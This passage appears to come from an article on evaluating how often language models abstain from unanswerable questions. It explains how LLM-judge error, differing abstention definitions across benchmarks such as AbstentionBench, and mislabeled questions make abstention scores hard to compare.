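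The judge might recognise one model's style of abstaining more easily than another's, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way. If both models really abstained on 80% of the questions, the judge's recognition rate would have to be 35 percentage points lower for s1.1 than for the other model. By the same calculation, a difference of 2.5 points would explain the gap between Qwen's 71% and GPT-4o's 69%. A test on 150 responses can't rule out a difference that small, so the order of those two models is uncertain.

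Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable without much more information. A reply that names the snake's voice actor in each of the two *Jungle Book* films counts as abstention in AbstentionBench and as a plain answer in Su and Cardie's study, while SUM's training reward accepts only "I don't know". Benchmarks also label questions differently, and labeling errors add to the judge's errors. Suppose 8% of a benchmark's "unanswerable" questions have answers, as in the Natural Questions sample. A model that handled every question correctly would abstain on only 92% of them, and a judge with Llama 3.1 8B's error rates would report a recall of about 77%. The same model would score 100% on a benchmark with perfect labels and a perfect judge.
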